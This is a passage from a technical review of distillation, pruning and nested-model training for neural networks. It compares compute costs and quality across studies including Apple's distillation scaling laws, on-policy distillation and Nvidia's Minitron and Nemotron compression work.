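A student with the same design as its teacher could in principle reproduce it perfectly. Stanton and colleagues measured how often the two gave the same top answer on test images. For a small digit-recognising network, agreement exceeded 99 per cent once the student had enough examples. For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, it stayed below 80 per cent even with the largest distillation set. When the teacher was five averaged ResNet-56 networks, agreement reached 86 per cent with the best of many ways of distorting the training images.

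A lack of capacity can't explain this, since the student and a single teacher had the same architecture. A shortage of examples wasn't the main cause either, because the student disagreed with the teacher even on images it had trained on. In Stanton and colleagues' experiment with a smaller network, ResNet-20, the student agreed with the teacher on 79 per cent of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83 per cent after 5,000.

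They then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's finished weights. When the teacher's weights made up 25 per cent of the mixture, the student still reached a different, worse solution. At 37.5 per cent, its agreement with the teacher jumped to nearly 100 per cent. Starting from the weights the teacher had before its own training made no difference. As with the networks that Safran and Shamir trained, a perfect solution existed but gradient descent could not reach it from a random start. A pruned copy of the teacher starts much closer to that solution, which may help when developers use distillation to repair pruned models.

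Close agreement between student and teacher matters most when the teacher is much better than the student could become on its own. Stanton and colleagues found that when the teacher was an ensemble, students that agreed with it more tended to be more accurate, and the student that agreed most always had the most reliable confidence. Later studies disagree about how general this is. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that closer agreement went with larger gains in image networks trained on little data, while *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation in language models.

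### A scaling law for distillation

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), from Apple, is the largest controlled study of distillation in language models. The researchers trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teachers' probabilities (λ = 1), at temperature 1, which gave the best results. Busbridge and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers preferred higher temperatures because they repeated their data.

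In one set of runs, they distilled six teachers into students of many sizes. In another, they kept the student fixed and varied how a given amount of teacher compute was divided between parameters and tokens. A small teacher trained for long and a large one trained briefly turned out to produce equally good students if the teachers had the same loss. The student's loss L_S therefore depends on the teacher only through the teacher's loss L_T:

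L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T/(d₁L̃))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

N is the student's size, D the number of tokens it distils on, and L̃ the loss it would have reached by training directly on the same number of tokens. The remaining letters are positive constants fitted to the results. The last bracket is the usual penalty for limited parameters and data. The two factors before it grow as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate.

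The formula predicted losses to within about 1 per cent, including for models stronger than those used to fit it. But it adds only positive terms to L_T, so it can't predict that a student will beat its teacher, although Busbridge and colleagues observed some students that did.

### When a better teacher makes a worse student

As the teacher's loss falls, the first term of the formula falls and the second rises. Past some point the second rises more than the first falls, and the student gets worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues explain it with a model in which the function to be learned is a sum of patterns. The teacher can use more patterns than the student, but the overall size of its weights is limited.

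Suppose there are nine patterns, each with a true weight of 3, and a teacher's squared weights can add up to at most 25. A teacher that represents only two patterns can give both their full weight, since 9 + 9 = 18. A teacher that represents all nine has to reduce each weight to 1.67. The larger teacher is more accurate overall, with a total squared error of 16 compared with 63 for the smaller one. But a student that can represent only those same two patterns would learn weights of 3 from the smaller teacher and 1.67 from the larger one, because the larger teacher uses part of its limited weight on patterns the student can't represent.

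Busbridge and colleagues reproduced the effect with small networks on an artificial puzzle that mixed easy and hard cases. Students of medium width did best with a teacher of intermediate size. The same thing happened when they fixed the teacher's size and extended its training, so the gap doesn't depend only on size. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) had proposed that the best teacher size follows directly from the student's size. Busbridge and colleagues treat that as the special case in which every teacher is compute-optimal.

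One remedy is to distil in stages, from the large teacher to a medium one and then to the small student. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) warns that errors can accumulate across the stages. Another remedy is to stop training the teacher early.

### What distillation costs

Busbridge and colleagues count the compute as

FLOPs ≈ 3F(N_S)D_S + F(N_T) × (δ₁D_S + 3δ₂D_T)

F(N) is the number of floating-point operations in a forward pass for one token in a model with N parameters, about 2N before a correction for attention. N_S and D_S are the student's parameters and distillation tokens, and N_T and D_T are the teacher's parameters and training tokens. The first term is the compute for training the student, the second is for producing the teacher's outputs on the student's text, and the third is for training the teacher. The switches δ₁ and δ₂ are 1 if the developer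 has to do the corresponding teacher computation and 0 if not.

With F(N) = 2N, producing the teacher's outputs takes more compute than training the student whenever the teacher is more than three times the student's size. Suppose a developer distils a 1-billion-parameter student on 1 trillion tokens, using an 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on 160 billion tokens. The last column of the table shows how much text the student could train on directly with the same compute.

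| What the developer pays for | Total compute (FLOP) | Direct training on |
|---|---|---|
| Student only | 6.0 × 10²¹ | 1 trillion tokens |
| Student and teacher's training | 1.4 × 10²² | 2.3 trillion |
| Student and teacher's outputs | 2.2 × 10²² | 3.7 trillion |
| All three | 3.0 × 10²² | 4.9 trillion |

The second row applies when the developer stores the outputs and reuses them for so many students that their cost per student is negligible.

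Busbridge and colleagues used their formula to find the best teacher and the best division of compute in each of these cases. Even when the teacher's compute is not counted, direct training matches distillation once the student has enough tokens or compute. This threshold rises with the student's size, so larger students benefit from distillation over a wider range of budgets. When the budget includes the teacher's training, direct training always gives the lower loss. Distillation therefore saves compute only if the student's budget is below the threshold and the teacher either already exists or has other uses, such as serving customers or teaching several students.

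If a developer trains a teacher for a single student, the teacher shouldn't be very large. As compute grows, the best teacher size rises until it is slightly above the student's and then levels off, because a larger teacher uses more compute for every distillation token. Beyond that point, extra compute is better used to overtrain the teacher.

This conclusion applies to loss on ordinary web text, which Busbridge and colleagues say is poorly suited to testing abilities such as reasoning. They also did not test students that learn from text generated by the teacher.

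### The patient teacher

In *Knowledge distillation*, Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021) had reached an apparently opposite conclusion about long training. They distilled a large image network into a ResNet-50, which needs about a tenth of the compute to run. The teacher and student always process the same version of an image, cropped the same way, and many training images are blends of two photographs. The teacher can give probabilities for any such image, even one too distorted to have a correct label.

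They tested this on four small and medium-sized datasets, the smallest with only 1,020 training images. After enough passes through the data, the student reached the teacher's accuracy on all four and beat ordinary training, with no overfitting even after a million passes. On ImageNet, the student scored 82.3 per cent in their longest run, compared with the teacher's 83.0. When they computed the teacher's outputs once per image and reused them, which is cheaper, the student began to overfit after about 600 passes. (Reaching the teacher's accuracy is not the same as reproducing its answers, so the result doesn't contradict Stanton and colleagues.)

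Busbridge and colleagues reply that their students also kept improving with longer distillation. But with a perfectly chosen teacher, they only matched students trained directly on the same number of tokens, and with any other teacher they did worse. Busbridge and colleagues are unsure why the two studies' results differ. Beyer's team repeated a small amount of data many times, while Busbridge's hardly repeated any. The studies also differ in domain, network design and number of possible answers.

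The most likely reason seems to be repetition. If a student has only 1,020 labelled photographs, more training cannot average out the noise in those labels, but a teacher can keep labelling new variations of the photographs. In web text, every additional token is a new label. If this explanation is right, a developer with very little text, such as the one who trained the Kazakh model on 9 billion tokens, is closer to Beyer's situation than to Apple's, though neither team tested that case.

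### How good the teacher has to be

In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) qualify Apple's finding that only the teacher's loss matters. They trained 24 teachers of 0.7 to 8 billion parameters on 10 to 300 billion tokens, then distilled each into a 1.7-billion-parameter student using 50 billion tokens. For each teacher they tried six values of λ and kept the best. Mixing the two loss terms generally worked better than using the teacher's outputs alone, and weaker teachers needed a smaller λ.

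The student's improvement followed the teacher's loss on text like the training text, especially at high λ, but not on other kinds of text or on benchmark questions. The table gives the average relative improvement in benchmark accuracy over a student trained without a teacher.

| Teacher's size | Teacher trained on 30 billion tokens | 100 billion | 300 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 1.3% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
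| 1.7 billion | 1.4% | 1.9% | 4.3% |
| 3.8 billion | 2.6% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| 8.0 billion | 4.3% | 3.2% | 2.8% |

Training the largest teacher for longer made the student worse, but longer training helped when the teacher was the student's own size. Even a teacher that was smaller than the student and had trained on less text helped somewhat. The differences are small, however. The student trained without a teacher averaged 40.1 per cent, so the drop from 4.3 to 2.8 in the bottom row is only about 0.6 percentage points.

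Lu and Liu compared students trained on the same number of tokens rather than with the same compute, but their results for ordinary training allow a rough compute comparison. Distillation improved the student's score by 4.3 per cent, to about 41.8 per cent. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained directly on 80 billion tokens scored 41.9 per cent, using 1.6 times the compute of the 50-billion-token run. Distilling from the 8-billion-parameter teacher takes about 2.6 times the compute of that run, before counting the teacher's own training. The same-size teacher, trained on 300 billion tokens, scored 43.2 per cent, so a developer who had it would do better to deploy it than to distil it. These figures support Apple's advice to train directly unless the teacher's training compute is already accounted for.

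*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) notes that developers increasingly use distillation to pretrain the best small language models.

### Full probabilities or sampled text

So far the student has learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible token. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 2 bytes per probability, storing these for 1 trillion tokens of text would take 256 petabytes. Keeping only the 16 most likely tokens at each position would reduce this to about 0.1 petabytes. If the probabilities aren't stored, the teacher has to run alongside the student during training.

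The alternative is to train the student with the ordinary loss on text the teacher generates. On average this moves the student towards the same probabilities, but each token conveys only one of the teacher's choices rather than the whole ranking. The advantages are that the student can use a different vocabulary, the developer can filter out wrong answers, and the teacher can be a commercial model that outputs only text. However, the student may also pick up unintended traits from the teacher. Lu and Liu say that recent commercial models rely mainly on teacher-generated text.

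### Learning from the student's own text

Whether the student is trained on text written by the teacher or on the teacher's full probabilities for fixed text, it always continues from text it didn't write, so it isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes.

On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write and the teacher mark. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published by an American AI company in 2025, compares ordinary distillation to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. Reinforcement learning is like playing alone and being told only who won. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade every move. It works as follows:

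1. The student writes an answer to a question.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes the probability it would have given to each token.
3. Each token earns a reward of log p − log q, where p is the teacher's probability for it and q the student's.
4. Training makes tokens with high rewards more likely and tokens with low rewards less likely, and the student writes new answers.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.4 and the teacher would have given it 0.01, the reward is −3.7. If the teacher would have given it 0.8, the reward is +0.7. The teacher only has to score the tokens, while the student generates them, which is the slower step.

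The negative of this reward, averaged over the student's choices, is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models. It penalises the student for writing things the teacher wouldn't, whereas ordinary distillation penalises the student for neglecting anything the teacher might write. A small student that can't learn all of the teacher's ways of solving a problem can therefore settle on one. But a student can't be rewarded for something it never writes, so developers usually train it on some of the teacher's text first.

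Thinking Machines Lab cites results from Alibaba's Qwen team for a small model that had already been trained on a teacher's text and scored 55.0 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American secondary schools. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 per cent in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation from the same starting point raised it to 74.4 per cent in 1,800 GPU hours.

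In the company's own experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model went from 60 to 70 per cent with about a ninth of the compute that further training on existing teacher-written text would have needed, or a thirtieth if the teacher still had to write the text. Both ratios are extrapolated, since nobody ran the longer training. The teacher that worked best was an already trained model of the same size as the student, although the calculation uses the compute of one four times as large. The savings therefore depend on training already done for the teacher, which doesn't always need to be larger than the student.

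Another of the company's experiments suggests why distillation takes so little compute. After training a model with reinforcement learning, the researchers distilled it back into the model they had started from. This took 7 to 10 times fewer steps and, by their estimate, 50 to 100 times less compute. Most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to searching for a strategy that works, with only one signal per answer. In distillation, the student gets a signal for every token and only has to learn the strategy the search found.

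### What the 2026 studies change

The capacity gap also appears in on-policy distillation. In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained teachers of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then paired them with students in the same size range, in all 25 combinations. The 14-billion-parameter student's peak score rose steadily with the teacher's size, from 77.7 to 87.3 per cent. The 0.5-billion-parameter student reached 40.8 per cent with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, but 39.0 with a 7-billion one and 37.7 with a 14-billion one. In general, a larger teacher helped only up to about the student's own size.

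Every student larger than its teacher outperformed it, and among teachers with equal scores, the smaller ones produced better students. A developer could therefore run the expensive reinforcement learning on a small model and distill the result into a larger one, which reverses the usual arrangement. When teacher and student were the same size, distillation came within half a percentage point of direct reinforcement learning at all five sizes. These results come from single runs on school and competition mathematics with one family of models.

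Bao and colleagues also found that the student's reward can keep rising after its accuracy has begun to fall. The developer should therefore test the student on questions kept out of training to decide when to stop.

Part of the trouble may be that much of the teacher's feedback concerns style. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that, in answers to mathematics problems, teacher and student differed 3.5 times as much on style tokens as on mathematical ones. Larger differences produce larger updates, so much of the student's training goes into learning the teacher's phrasing. Their method sets the size of each update by how much the student's own earlier training changed its preference for that token, and drops the update if the teacher's feedback opposes that change. With students of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy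 on six mathematics tests by 7.8 to 10.4 percentage points over the standard method.

*Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) applies the method at an earlier stage of training. The student writes continuations of up to 512 tokens, and the paper compares student and teacher on the student's 16 most likely tokens rather than only the one it wrote. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies teachers that provide only text. The student still writes its own answers, but the feedback has to come from comparing them with the teacher's.

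### Reasoning traces

Models that reason at length before answering write out their steps, and a student can train on this text. The Chinese developer DeepSeek popularized this approach in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that DeepSeek fine-tuned existing open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on the students.

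*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares this with applying reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter model. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports benchmark averages of 71.55 for the distilled model and 58.45 for the one trained directly. The small model evidently had the capacity to carry out the reasoning once it had examples, but had not discovered it through its own trial and error. This makes it the strongest case so far for a large network that is needed only for learning.

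It is less clear how far the result generalises. Mistral, a French developer, made the same comparison with a 24-billion-parameter model and got 60.71 with distillation and 58.91 with reinforcement learning alone, a gap of under 2 points instead of 13. The two methods can also be combined. In the Qwen team's results, reinforcement learning added 12.6 points to a model that had already learned from a teacher's text. The distilled models also benefit from what R1 learned, but their scores don't account for the resources used to train it. The scores therefore show what a developer gains from having such a teacher, not whether building one for a single student would be worthwhile.

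## Comparing the full cost with training a small network from scratch

Training a large network, pruning it and retraining what is left takes two training runs, while training a network of the final size directly takes one. If both methods produce networks of the same size and shape, inference takes the same compute, so the choice depends on training compute and quality. Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation does worse than direct training when the compute budget includes training the teacher. Pruning might do better than distillation because the small network also inherits some of the large one's weights.

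### What image networks showed

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) tested this on image networks in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*. They took the small networks that six structured pruning methods had produced, replaced their weights with new random ones and trained them from the start. Choosing how long to train them was difficult, because a small network uses much less compute than the large one for the same number of passes through the data. So they also tried longer runs, which used at most as much compute as the large network's training. They also tested a method that removes scattered single weights. The table gives three of their results, as accuracy on ImageNet.

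| Network | Removed | Pruned and fine-tuned | New weights, same number of passes | New weights, longer run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | some channels | 72.6% | 72.8% | 73.0% |
| VGG-11 | half the channels | 68.6% | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 60% of single weights | 76.1% | 73.7% | 74.9% |

With structured pruning, the small network trained from scratch for longer matched or beat the pruned network in nearly every comparison. VGG-11 with half its channels scored slightly higher than the full VGG-11's 70.8 per cent. When pruning removed scattered individual weights instead, the pruned networks mostly kept a clear lead on ImageNet.

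Liu and colleagues concluded that structured pruning is useful mainly for finding a good shape for a network, meaning how many channels each layer should have. In VGG-16, one pruning method kept all 128 channels of the fourth layer but only about 48 of the 512 in the eleventh. VGG networks trained from scratch with such shapes needed only a fifth as many parameters as evenly narrowed ones to reach the same accuracy. A shape found on one VGG network also worked fairly well for another on different images, so the next developer might not need to train a large network at all. But on ResNets and DenseNets, the shapes that pruning found were often no better than even narrowing.

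*Dynamical Isometry* (2021) disputes the main result. Liu's team had fine-tuned the pruned ImageNet networks for 20 passes at a low learning rate. With 90 passes and a better learning-rate schedule, a pruned ResNet-34 beat the best network trained from scratch. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) also found fine-tuning generally ahead, by a wide margin on ImageNet. But 90 passes is as long as the large network's own training, so the small network trained from scratch should have been given more compute too. *Dynamical Isometry* shows that inherited weights are a better starting point than random ones, but not whether they justify the compute used to train the large network.

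### Training large, then compressing

In *Train Large, Then Compress*, Li, Wallace and colleagues (2020) gave every network the same training time. They trained versions of RoBERTa, a language model that fills in missing words, with 3 to 24 layers and widths of 256 to 1,536. Each step took longer in the larger models, but they reached a given loss in less time because they needed fewer steps. This advantage disappeared at the largest sizes.

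The researchers trained models of each size for a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, and fine-tuned them to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then compressed the models in two ways, by rounding the weights to fewer bits and by repeatedly deleting the smallest 15 per cent of weights and fine-tuning briefly. Under most memory limits, a large model compressed heavily was more accurate than a small one compressed lightly. The best combinations removed 30 to 40 per cent of the weights and rounded the rest to 6 or 8 bits.

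The larger models were also further from the end of their training, which might have made them easier to compress. To check, Li and colleagues took copies saved at different stages of pretraining and rounded them to 4 bits. Accuracy fell by about the same amount at every stage. They did not repeat the check for pruning, and Springer's team later found that much longer pretraining makes models more fragile.

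This is good evidence that training a larger model first and then deleting weights can be worth the extra training, but because the deleted weights were scattered, doing so mainly saves memory.

### The comparison at the scale of language models

Xu and colleagues repeated Liu's comparison on an 8-billion-parameter language model, which they trained on 200 billion tokens, pruned, and retrained on 50 billion. For each pruned model, they also trained a model with the same shape, or the same pattern of zeros, from random weights. They trained one version of this small model on only the 50 billion retraining tokens and another on all 250 billion. The table gives average accuracy on eight tests.

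| Pruning method | Small model, 50 billion tokens | Pruned model | Small model, 250 billion tokens | Pruned model's lead over the 250-billion run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron, layers | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% | −1.8 |
| Minitron, channels | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% | −1.2 |
| Sheared LLaMA | 58.4% | 65.9% | 65.3% | +0.6 |
| FLAP | 57.7% | 66.5% | 65.1% | +1.4 |
| SparseGPT, two of four | 62.1% | 66.7% | 67.1% | −0.4 |
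| Wanda, two of four | 61.5% | 66.7% | 66.2% | +0.5 |
| Wanda, scattered | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% | +0.9 |
| SparseGPT, scattered | 61.9% | 67.5% | 66.3% | +1.2 |

Every pruned model beats the small model trained from scratch on 50 billion tokens, by 3.7 to 8.8 points. When the small model is trained on 250 billion tokens, FLAP and Sheared LLaMA, both structured pruning methods, still stay ahead of it, but SparseGPT with the two-of-four pattern, which removes single weights, falls slightly behind. These results only partly fit the paper's abstract, which says that training from scratch catches up with structured pruning but not with the removal of single weights.

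Many of these differences may be due to chance. The researchers report a standard error of 0.4 to 2.2 points for each test. If the errors are independent, the standard error is about 0.4 points for an average of eight tests and 0.6 points for the difference between two averages. Only Minitron's layer pruning and FLAP differ from their small models by clearly more than two standard errors. Most of FLAP's lead comes from BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test on which it scored 8.7 points higher. It also predicted text better, with a perplexity of 7.97 against 8.82. Variation between runs adds to the uncertainty.

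The abstract also reports that the benefit of pruning nearly vanishes at the highest pruning ratio, 81 per cent, but this is true only when pruning removes whole layers. The next table shows the pruned model's lead over a small model trained on the same 50 billion tokens.

| Parameters removed | Lead when removing layers | Lead when removing channels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +3.7 | +6.4 |
| 62.5% | +1.2 | +8.0 |
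| 75% | +0.7 | +5.0 |
| 81.3% | −0.2 | +5.1 |

At 81.3 per cent, layer pruning leaves 2 of the 32 layers, and what they had learned to do depended on the other 30. Channel pruning keeps all 32 layers but makes each much narrower, and the narrower layers are evidently still a useful starting point.

### Counting compute instead of tokens

Giving both routes 250 billion tokens favours pruning, because its first 200 billion go through a larger model. By the 6ND formula, training the parent takes 6 × 8 billion × 200 billion, or 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and retraining the pruned model on the remaining 50 billion takes 1.35 × 10²¹, for a total of about 1.1 × 10²². Training the small model from scratch on 250 billion tokens takes 6.8 × 10²¹. The compute used by the whole pruning pipeline could have trained the small model on about 405 billion tokens.

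Nobody trained a small model from scratch with exactly the pipeline's compute, but Xu and colleagues trained the structured shapes from scratch on 500 billion tokens, which takes 23 per cent more. Perplexity fell to 8.46 for Minitron's layer-pruned shape, 8.15 for its channel-pruned shape, 8.30 for Sheared LLaMA's and 8.28 for FLAP's. Interpolating between the 250- and 500-billion-token runs suggests that a small model trained with equal compute would beat both Minitron versions comfortably and Sheared LLaMA narrowly. FLAP would still have lower perplexity than the small model, with roughly equal accuracy. The pipeline's compute total leaves out the compute Sheared LLaMA needs to learn its masks.

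The comparison is different when pruning removes scattered weights. The researchers' chips run no faster when weights are zero, so training a model with scattered zeros from scratch on 250 billion tokens takes as much machine time as the pruning pipeline, and the pruned model keeps its lead of about a point. But a developer would have little reason to choose either. An ordinary small model, with the shape Minitron's channel pruning produced, scored 67.5 per cent after 250 billion tokens, within a point of the best model with scattered zeros. It needed little more than half the arithmetic to train and runs faster on any chip.

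If a developer wants one small model and has no parent model, the evidence favours training the small model directly for longer. One gap in this evidence is that Xu and colleagues retrained their pruned models on plain text, whereas Nvidia's developers distil from the parent. Distillation could improve the pruned models, but it would also add to the cost.

### When the parent is free or shared

Many developers can download a good parent, so the pipeline requires only the 1.35 × 10²¹ FLOP of retraining, a fifth of what the 250-billion-token run takes. The parent is also likely to be better than one they could train themselves. Xu and colleagues also pruned Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B and retrained it on 50 billion tokens. The versions pruned with Minitron's channel method and FLAP scored 70.1 and 68.3 per cent, while networks of the same shapes trained from scratch on ten times as much text scored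 68.5 and 66.9. Sheared LLaMA tied with its from-scratch counterpart at 67.0, and layer pruning still trailed its counterpart, at 63.4 against 67.3.

The advantage of pruned models shrinks slowly with more retraining. After retraining on 500 billion tokens, models pruned from Meta's parent model still scored 1.9 to 5.2 points higher than small models trained from scratch on the same 500 billion tokens. The lead was 0.8 to 3.8 points for models pruned from the researchers' own parent model.

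Sharing a parent between several small models has a similar effect. For k models of 4.5 billion parameters, pruning takes 9.6 + 1.35k and direct training on 250 billion tokens takes 6.75k, both in units of 10²¹ FLOP. Pruning therefore takes less compute in total for two or more models. For three, it takes 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, against 2.0 × 10²² for direct training. With a method such as Minitron's, this saving comes with lower quality, because the pruned models did worse than those trained directly on 250 billion tokens.

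The parent may also be a product in its own right. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, the paper that introduced Minitron, pruned Nvidia's Nemotron-4 15B to about 8 and 4 billion parameters, using 94 billion tokens for each. An older Nvidia model with 8 billion parameters had used 3.8 trillion, 40 times as many, and scored 54.7 per cent on MMLU against the pruned model's 63.8. (The two also trained on different data, so the gap doesn't measure pruning alone.)

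For the whole family, though, compute fell only 1.8-fold. The three models have 15.6, 8.3 and 4.2 billion parameters. If all three are trained on the same 8 trillion tokens, the parent accounts for 15.6 of every 28.1 units of compute, and pruning can't reduce the compute spent on the parent. The figure of 40 also covers only tokens, so it leaves out the parent's forward passes during distillation. These add about 60 per cent to the compute needed to train the 8.3-billion-parameter model and more than double it for the 4.2-billion-parameter model.

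### From a 20-trillion-token parent to a 4-billion-parameter model

Nvidia has published enough about a later model family to trace the training compute from parent to deployed model. These are hybrid models, in which Mamba layers replace most of the attention layers and keep a fixed-size summary instead of a growing cache. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), the parent has 12 billion parameters and trained on 20 trillion tokens. Its weights take 22.9 GiB at 16 bits. Nvidia wanted the model to handle texts of 128,000 tokens on an A10G, a chip with 22 GiB of memory. The developers reserved some of that memory for software and for a component that reads images, which left 19.66 GiB for everything else.

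Hundreds of network shapes would have fitted. The developers first compared three depths, distilling each for 6 billion tokens. The versions with 52, 54 and 56 of the original 62 layers averaged 44.9, 47.4 and 51.5 per cent on reasoning tests, so they kept 56. They distilled the 56-layer model for 60 billion tokens, then narrowed it in three ways and trained each version on another 19 billion tokens. They trained the best version, which had 8.9 billion parameters, on another 76 billion tokens, mostly in passages of 8,192 tokens and later in much longer ones. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning and used a short round of distillation to repair skills that the reinforcement learning had damaged.

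In March 2026 Nvidia in turn made a smaller model from the 9-billion-parameter one. *Nemotron 3 Nano 4B* (2026) describes cutting the layers from 56 to 42 and the hidden channels from 4,480 to 3,136, then training the smaller model by distillation on 213 billion tokens. After more fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Nvidia released it with its weights rounded to 8 or about 4 bits. The 4-bit version generates 18 tokens a second on a small robotics computer with 8 GB of memory, up to twice as fast as the 9-billion-parameter model.

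The compute figures below include the teacher's forward passes but leave out fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

| Stage | Tokens | Approximate compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the 12-billion parent | 20 trillion | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Testing candidate shapes | 75 billion | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Distilling the 9-billion model | 136 billion | 1.1 × 10²² |
| Distilling the 4-billion model | 213 billion | 9 × 10²¹ |

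All the compression together is less than 2 per cent of the parent's pretraining. Even the separate base version of the 9-billion-parameter model, a general starting point for other developers, took only 482 billion tokens of distillation.

If Nvidia had wanted only the 9-billion-parameter model, training it directly on the same 20 trillion tokens would have taken about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter less than the route through the parent. Training all three sizes directly would have taken about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice as much as Nvidia's route. Nvidia did not train the smaller sizes from scratch, so nobody knows how good they would have been, or whether they would have needed all 20 trillion tokens.

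### Training several sizes at once

Nested models go a step further and share even the retraining. The smaller models are parts of the largest and use the same weights. MatFormer, which Kudugunta and colleagues introduced in 2023, brought the idea to transformers, and Google's Gemma 3n uses it. A developer can train a nested model from the start or convert an existing one. Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron Elastic*, converted the 12-billion-parameter Nemotron as follows:

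1. Score the channels, heads and layers by importance. Reorder the channels and heads so that the most important come first.
2. For each training example, pick one of three sizes: 12, 9 or 6 billion parameters. A small extra network, the router, decides how much of each component that size keeps, and masks switch off the rest.
3. Train the active weights to match the predictions of a frozen copy of the original model. Penalise the router if its choices miss the target size.
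4. After training, cut out the two smaller models. They need no further training.

If a layer has 20,000 channels, for example, the middle model might use the first 15,000 and the smallest the first 10,000. All three models share those 10,000, so training that improves one model can make another worse. When every size got an equal share of the long-text training, the largest model scored 72.3 per cent on a mathematics competition. Giving it half the examples raised that to 75.8, but the smallest model's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 55.3 to 53.8.

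The whole run took 110 billion tokens. The largest model averaged 77.4 per cent on six tests, the same as the original. The middle one averaged 76.0, the same as the 9-billion-parameter model Nvidia had pruned separately, and the smallest averaged 70.6. Only about 31 billion of the tokens went through the smallest model, so it must have gained a good deal from having its weights trained as part of the larger ones.

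Taghibakhshi and colleagues calculate that compressing the two smaller models separately would take 750 billion tokens, seven times as many. That figure is partly an estimate and includes 480 billion tokens for testing candidate shapes. The Nano 2 report describes only about 75 billion tokens of such tests for the 9-billion-parameter model. If the smaller of the two needed the same number, separate compression would take roughly 420 billion tokens, which is closer to four times as many.

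Nvidia's next attempt started from a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3.6 billion of which are active for each token. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that the model was pretrained on 25 trillion tokens. In *Star Elastic*, Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues (2026) used another 160 billion tokens to nest models of 23 and 12 billion parameters inside it.

| Test | Nested 12 billion | Nested 23 billion | Nested 30 billion | Original |
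|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 78.5% | 85.6% | 88.5% | 87.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 55.2% | 67.3% | 72.7% | 71.8% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 57.4% | 69.8% | 72.1% | 73.1% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 68.3% | 76.1% | 78.6% | 78.9% |
| Tau-Bench (airline customer service) | 24.7% | 38.7% | 43.3% | 44.7% |

The largest model lost almost no performance from having the other two nested inside it. The smallest kept 89 per cent of the original's score in mathematics but only 55 per cent in airline customer service. Nobody trained standalone models of 12 or 23 billion parameters with this design, so the results don't show whether nesting beats direct training.

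All three models fit in 58.9 GB, the size of the largest alone, while separate copies would need about 126 GB. On one H100 chip, the middle model generated text 1.8 times as fast as the largest, and the smallest 2.4 times as fast. Much of the speedup probably comes from spare memory, which let the chip serve 108 requests at once with the middle model and 224 with the smallest, compared with 36 with the largest. A service can also switch between models within one response. Using the middle model for the reasoning and the largest for the final answer generally gave the best balance of accuracy and speed.

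### Choosing a route

In the table below, tokens are scarce if the developer can train a model of a few billion parameters on only tens of billions of tokens, and plentiful at several hundred billion or more. The advice assumes that the model has to run faster on ordinary chips, which rules out scattered zeros, and that the developer removes channels rather than a large share of the layers. The rows for several sizes are based mainly on Nvidia's results, which don't include a comparison with direct training.

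| Parent available? | Tokens | Sizes wanted | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Scarce | One | Prune and retrain. This is where pruning has its largest lead. |
| Yes | Scarce | Several | Convert the parent into a nested model. |
| Yes | Plentiful | One | Prune and retrain for longer. The lead at 500 billion tokens was roughly 1 to 5 points, and may disappear in longer runs. |
| Yes | Plentiful | Several | Use a nested model, or prune each size separately if quality matters more than cost. |
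| No | Scarce | One | Train the small model on all the available text. Training a parent first gained at most 1.4 points, for 1.6 times the compute. |
| No | Plentiful | One | Train the small model directly, for longer. |
| No | Scarce or plentiful | Several | Train the largest and derive the others from it, especially if the largest will be deployed too. |

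## Checking what the smaller network has lost

Most of these comparisons use average scores, which can stay the same while a network gets worse at some things and better at others. If the smaller network does worse on particular kinds of input, the discarded parameters were helping the finished network handle those inputs, not only helping it learn.

### Rare and ambiguous images

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues looked for such losses in image networks. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 30 times with all its weights and 30 times at each of four pruning ratios, gradually removing the smallest weights during training. These repeated runs let them separate the effect of pruning from ordinary variation between runs.

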